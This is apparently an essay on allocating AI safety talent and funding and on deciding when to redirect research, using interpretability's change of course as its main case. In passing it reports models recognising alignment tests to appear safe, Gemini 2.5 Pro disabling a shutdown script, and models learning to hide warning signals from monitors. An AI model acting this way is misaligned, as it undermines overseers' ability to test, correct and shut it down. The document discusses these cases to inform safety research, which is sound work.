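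Access to unreleased models is a harder constraint, and some work needs more than access. MATS Research reports that building a safety technique into a commercial product is a separate job from research, because the technique must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. People can't study that job outside the leading companies, which mostly fill it with their own experienced engineers. Someone offered this job may do more good by taking it than by joining an outside team, particularly if their research was on monitors that a company would have to deploy.

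#### Other missing roles

The shortages extend beyond research. Information security staff are clearly needed after the incidents of 2026, several of which began with a badly isolated test, and nearly half of the positions at AI companies on one prominent job board listed security skills. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found very few programmes that train people for this work. It also reports difficulty in hiring senior operations staff, whom organisations need in order to grow easily. A detection team with three good researchers and a chaotic testing system may benefit more from hiring a security engineer than a fourth researcher.

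Grantmakers are scarce too, with only about 30 to 60 working on AI safety worldwide. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, said a lack of staff had held back its grants. He also said that when his team looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. A funder that only hired more people to read applications would still face this shortage of projects.

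### What steers newcomers

People choose projects they can start, finish and get credit for, rather than comparing marginal values. A commenter on *A rocket interpretability analogy* says interpretability is popular because researchers can define a project clearly and quickly see whether it is working. The commenter thinks most directions that could actually help to align very capable AI lack these advantages and are miserable to work on. If this is right, equal salaries across areas will still leave too many people in interpretability.

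Career incentives have a similar effect. Fellowships select mainly for research skills, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that the field rewards researchers more than people who lead organisations, unlike most companies or governments. Students who run university safety groups gain experience that is useful for organising programmes, but many still aim for technical research, partly because it pays better. Even founders of new organisations often need a research record to get funding. An area that lacks managers can therefore keep attracting researchers, because a research job is the most visible reward.

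Grant announcements can change what people work on before funders award any money. Students can learn which experience future funders might value from a list of wanted topics, like the one Open Philanthropy published in 2025. That list included both open-ended topics, such as new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, and well-defined ones, such as interpretability benchmarks. But a student with three months and a modest computer will probably choose the benchmark. To attract people to the harder problem, a funder would need to offer longer grants and accept a well-documented failure as a good result.

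Funders can also seek out people to do the work. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* describes "active grantmaking", where a grantmaker plans a missing organisation and pitches it to possible founders, or persuades an existing team to start a new line of work. This suits capability prediction especially well, since few newcomers would find it on their own. For example, a funder could write the plan for a team that builds harder public tests of dangerous abilities, recruit a senior interpretability researcher to lead it, and pay for a research manager from the start.

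## Decide when to redirect a research programme

A funder must eventually decide whether to continue a programme. By then people have built tools and careers around the work, and few programmes fail so clearly that nobody can defend them. Interpretability is a useful case because two of its leading teams changed direction, a year apart, and published their reasons.

### How interpretability changed course

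Anthropic's interpretability team originally aimed to reverse-engineer language models completely. The earliest language-model work listed in its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, from December 2021, used toy models. In 2022 the team studied superposition, in which a network packs many unrelated concepts into one neuron, so that most neurons have no single meaning. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described the effort to overcome superposition as a foundation for the team's later goals. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offered a way to separate the concepts, first in a one-layer model in 2023 and then in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in 2024. By March 2025 the team could trace some of the steps behind an answer. For example, when a model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, its "Dallas" feature activated a "Texas" feature, which helped to activate "Austin".

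These results made Amodei optimistic. In 2025 he set Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that within five to ten years there would be an "MRI for AI", a check-up that could diagnose problems in even very advanced models. He was in a hurry because he thought extremely powerful AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. The 2027 goal doesn't define "reliably" or "most", so it is unclear what would count as missing it.

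Google DeepMind's team changed course first. On 1 December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which gives two main reasons. The first was disappointment with the progress of ambitious work, including their own. Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now mattered, that of large models acting as agents and reasoning at length. The second was that models had begun to recognise tests and exploit flaws in their training, so researchers could study real safety problems instead of toy versions.

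In the essay's main example, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misalignment unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team steered the model away from this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. The steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did no better, although researchers had put far more effort into them.

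DeepMind's team now starts by choosing a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help advanced AI go well. It then chooses a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for that goal, and tries the simplest methods first. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its chain of thought and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they did not need a white-box method.

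Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026, when Lindsey announced that it would focus on work that should matter within 6 to 18 months. His reasons are largely about current safety needs. Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable warning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The incidents of 2026 also created a need for people who could work out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The team already had users for such work, since Anthropic had said in October that interpretability methods were an important part of its alignment assessments.

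Disappointing results are a reason for a funder to expect less from ambitious work anywhere. A new need inside Anthropic is a reason for Anthropic's own team to switch, but it is weaker evidence about what a university group without access to unreleased models should do. DeepMind's leading example was Lindsey's experiment, so the two decisions are only partly independent evidence. Anthropic may also have changed its methods more than its aim, because Amodei's 2027 goal is closer to catching misbehaviour in current models than to fully explaining how they work.

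### The case for ambitious work

Within a week of DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that full understanding would help most when several explanations fit a model's behaviour, such as when it might be scheming. Programmers can look for a bug by printing a few values at a time, but a proper debugger quickly reveals wrong assumptions they didn't know they had made. Gao also argues that future AI will probably look very different from current models, so developers who don't know why a safety method works won't know when it is about to stop working.

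Gao also thinks that ambitious researchers can measure their progress. They can propose a circuit, the connected components that supposedly produce a behaviour, then disable everything outside it and check whether the behaviour remains. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so there is plenty of room to improve. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which together contain over 1,500 channels. Gao's team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

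However, the team found these circuits in models it had trained specially to be easy to interpret, and Gao next hopes to build an interpretable version of GPT-1, a model OpenAI released in 2018. The results are good evidence that the field is progressing, but they give little reason to expect that it will understand leading models in time.

One commenter on Gao's essay thinks full understanding is unattainable, because confirming even one answer about a model requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it, and models often compensate when researchers disable a component. Another commenter replies that the pragmatic approach is limited, because developers who find a warning signal then use it to improve the model, which gives the model an incentive to hide the signal. Deeper understanding might let them correct the cause instead. This is probably the best reason to continue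 some ambitious work, because the problem gets worse as developers rely more on their monitors.

The researcher Richard Ngo objected to how DeepMind's team was choosing its research. He is sceptical of theories of change, and of asking whether work will pay off within ten years, because important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton, for example, could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world before he invented it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts that undirected science may produce breakthroughs that focused work would miss, and wants some of the field to pursue it. But it predicts that too many researchers will choose such work anyway, because they enjoy it.

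Ngo's argument supports exempting some research, but not most of it, from needing a theory of impact. Newton is an example chosen with hindsight, and few people remember the equally curious scientists who found nothing. Unforeseen benefits also may not improve safety. For example, according to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the discovery of induction heads, a mechanism Anthropic's researchers studied in 2022, led to better designs for another type of language model.

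Buck Shlegeris judged in 2026 that the field had displaced a lot of other valuable work, which the staffing counts make plausible. But a disappointing result doesn't prove that starting the work was a mistake, because a project with a 30% chance of success can be worth starting and will still usually fail. A fairer criticism is that researchers took too long to check whether the work was failing. DeepMind's team says this about its own work on SAEs, which it thinks would have progressed much faster with proxy tasks.

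### What a trial is worth

An example with invented units shows how much a funder should pay to check. A programme costs 50 units and has a 30% chance of returning 200. Otherwise it returns nothing. Starting it blind is worth

$$0.3\times200-50=10$$

Suppose a trial costing 5 units could show for certain whether the programme would succeed. The funder would go ahead only in the 30% of cases where it would, and gain 150 each time:

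$$0.3\times150-5=40$$

Real trials make mistakes. If this one is right 80% of the time, the funder misses a fifth of the good programmes and pays for a fifth of the bad ones:

$$0.3\times0.8\times150-0.7\times0.2\times50-5=24$$

The trial still more than doubles the value of the programme. It would not be worth its cost if its result were correct less than 62.5% of the time. Below about 56%, it would be useless even if it were free, because a bad result would still leave the programme's chance of success above the 25% it needs to break even, and the funder would go ahead anyway.

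More test cases make a trial more accurate. Suppose a new interpretability tool either raises an auditor's success rate from 50% to 65% or does nothing, and the funder will continue if the measured gain is at least 7.5 percentage points. With 56 runs using the tool and 56 without it, the funder makes the right choice about 79% of the time. With 200 of each, the funder is right more than 93% of the time, and the trial's value rises from about 23 units to 35. The funder should therefore be willing to pay nearly 12 extra units for the larger trial.

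### When a proxy task replaces the goal

These calculations assume that passing the trial remains a sign of real success, but a measure becomes less informative once people optimise for it (Goodhart's law). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

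SAE research had a similar problem. DeepMind's team measured how accurately its SAEs reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be for an SAE to be useful for safety.

A team that replaces a poor proxy with a task closer to safety can still be misled by the new task. In the work on Sonnet 4.5, several steering directions completely stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, but did not reveal the misbehaviour that a better direction did. A team that wanted only to reduce such mentions could have settled for any of these weaker directions. Rewarding the team for the amount of misbehaviour it uncovered would have been worse, because it could then have succeeded by steering a well-behaved model into behaving badly.

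Drift like this can make a trial much less informative. In the invented example, 80% of good programmes and 20% of bad ones passed, but 60% of bad ones might pass once researchers learn to satisfy the test.

| Trial | Good programmes that pass | Bad programmes that pass | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 40 |
| Right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | 24 |
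| The same trial after drift | 80% | 60% | 10 |

After drift, the funder does no better than by starting blind, and may be more confident because the programme has passed a test.

DeepMind's team recommends regularly looking for ways a proxy could diverge from the goal, and changing the proxy when it does. This is sensible, but it also lets a team drop any test it is failing. A second test, which somebody outside the team keeps secret until the review, would guard against both a diverging proxy and a team dropping tests it fails. Lindsey's approach is to explore freely and use objective tasks mainly for validation at the end, which gives researchers less opportunity to optimise for them. DeepMind's team thinks this suits Lindsey's group unusually well because the group has excellent research taste and can study new models before almost anyone else.

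### Write the decision down first

Before a programme starts, the funder and the researchers should agree on four things:

1. Which result would change the plan, and which outside events would. Testing SAEs more thoroughly would not have warned Anthropic about the incidents that later changed its team's priorities.
2. A proxy task and a simple baseline, such as a probe or automated prompting, with the same time and computing power as the new method.
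3. A review date, and someone outside the project who will take part.
4. Which long-term work will continue if the trial fails, and why.

For the interpretability tool, the first three might look like this (again with invented figures):

> By 30 June 2027, an auditor using the tool will find planted faults at least 7.5 percentage points more often than the same auditor using automated prompting at equal cost. An outside team will choose the faults, and we will run each method 200 times. If the tool falls short, we will stop developing it and spend the remaining money on testing existing tools.

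Anthropic set a goal much like this in February 2026, for finding weaknesses in its own safeguards. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had until 1 January 2027 to build a method at least as good as the combined efforts of outside participants in its bug bounty programme. It had "moderate confidence" of success, and reached the goal in October. Anthropic assessed the result itself, so a funder would want to add an independent judge, as well as a statement of what happens after a failure.

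Moving a review date can be reasonable. In May 2026, ten days before a deadline for its "Moonshot R&D" projects, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months because it had decided that the same resources would do more for safety on another goal. It gave that reason publicly before the deadline passed, which makes the decision easier to trust than one explained only after a failure. A second or third postponement would deserve more suspicion.

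The fourth item is the hardest to judge. DeepMind's team wants to judge ambitious work by its results on practical tasks, like everything else, while Gao wants increasingly strict tests of whether an explanation is correct. A long-term programme can reasonably use Gao's tests if it also sets dated milestones, such as explaining a certain share of a small model's behaviour by 2028. So far, experiments comparing SAEs and other tools with simpler methods have not refuted Gao's argument that future models will require deeper understanding, so it remains a reason for a long-term share.

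The share can be small because the possible return is large. A programme that costs 5 units and might return 200 needs only a 2.5% chance of success to break even. Its value also depends on who else is funding it. Ambitious work becomes more neglected as DeepMind's and Anthropic's teams move away from it, but private money may replace some of the lost support. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed acquiring or working with the interpretability start-up Goodfire. OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who argues that neural networks may be easier to understand than people thought. A philanthropist could concentrate on funding researchers who will publish their work in full, which a company might not allow.

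### Stopping too late and too early

A team that should have stopped a line of research usually still has progress to report. DeepMind's researchers could report better SAE designs throughout 2024, and each was a reasonable next step from the last.

The arithmetic can also favour continuing at every review. Suppose a team needs another 20 units and has a 15% chance of returning 200. The expected return is 30, which is more than the 20 needed, so the team should continue, however much it has already spent. If it fails and makes the same estimate at the next review, it should continue again. Even if the 15% estimate were correct every time, the chance of five failures in a row would be 44%, so five failures alone wouldn't clearly show that the estimate was too high. The team therefore needs to write down, before each extension, what it expects to see halfway through if the work is succeeding.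 If that doesn't happen, it should lower its estimate.

Stopping too early is harder to notice, because it feels like discipline and nobody sees what the abandoned work would have found. DeepMind's team tries to learn within two weeks whether a new direction is working, and recommends at most one extension, also with a fixed limit. But researchers on one project that Lindsey supervised spent a month or two exploring, without a clear goal, what a model's "assistant" character is. They eventually found an internal direction for that character, which led to a concrete test of whether strengthening it makes a model harder to jailbreak. A strict two-week limit might have ended the project before they found anything.

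To see when an extension is worthwhile, suppose in the earlier example that half of good programmes and a tenth of bad ones show promise during a trial costing 5 units. If a programme shows no promise, its chance of success falls from 30% to 19%. That is too low to justify spending the full 50 units, but a second trial would be worth about 10, twice its cost. If the second trial also shows no promise, the chance falls to about 12%, and a third would be worth only about 4, less than its cost. With these numbers, the team should extend the trial once and stop if it still shows no promise.
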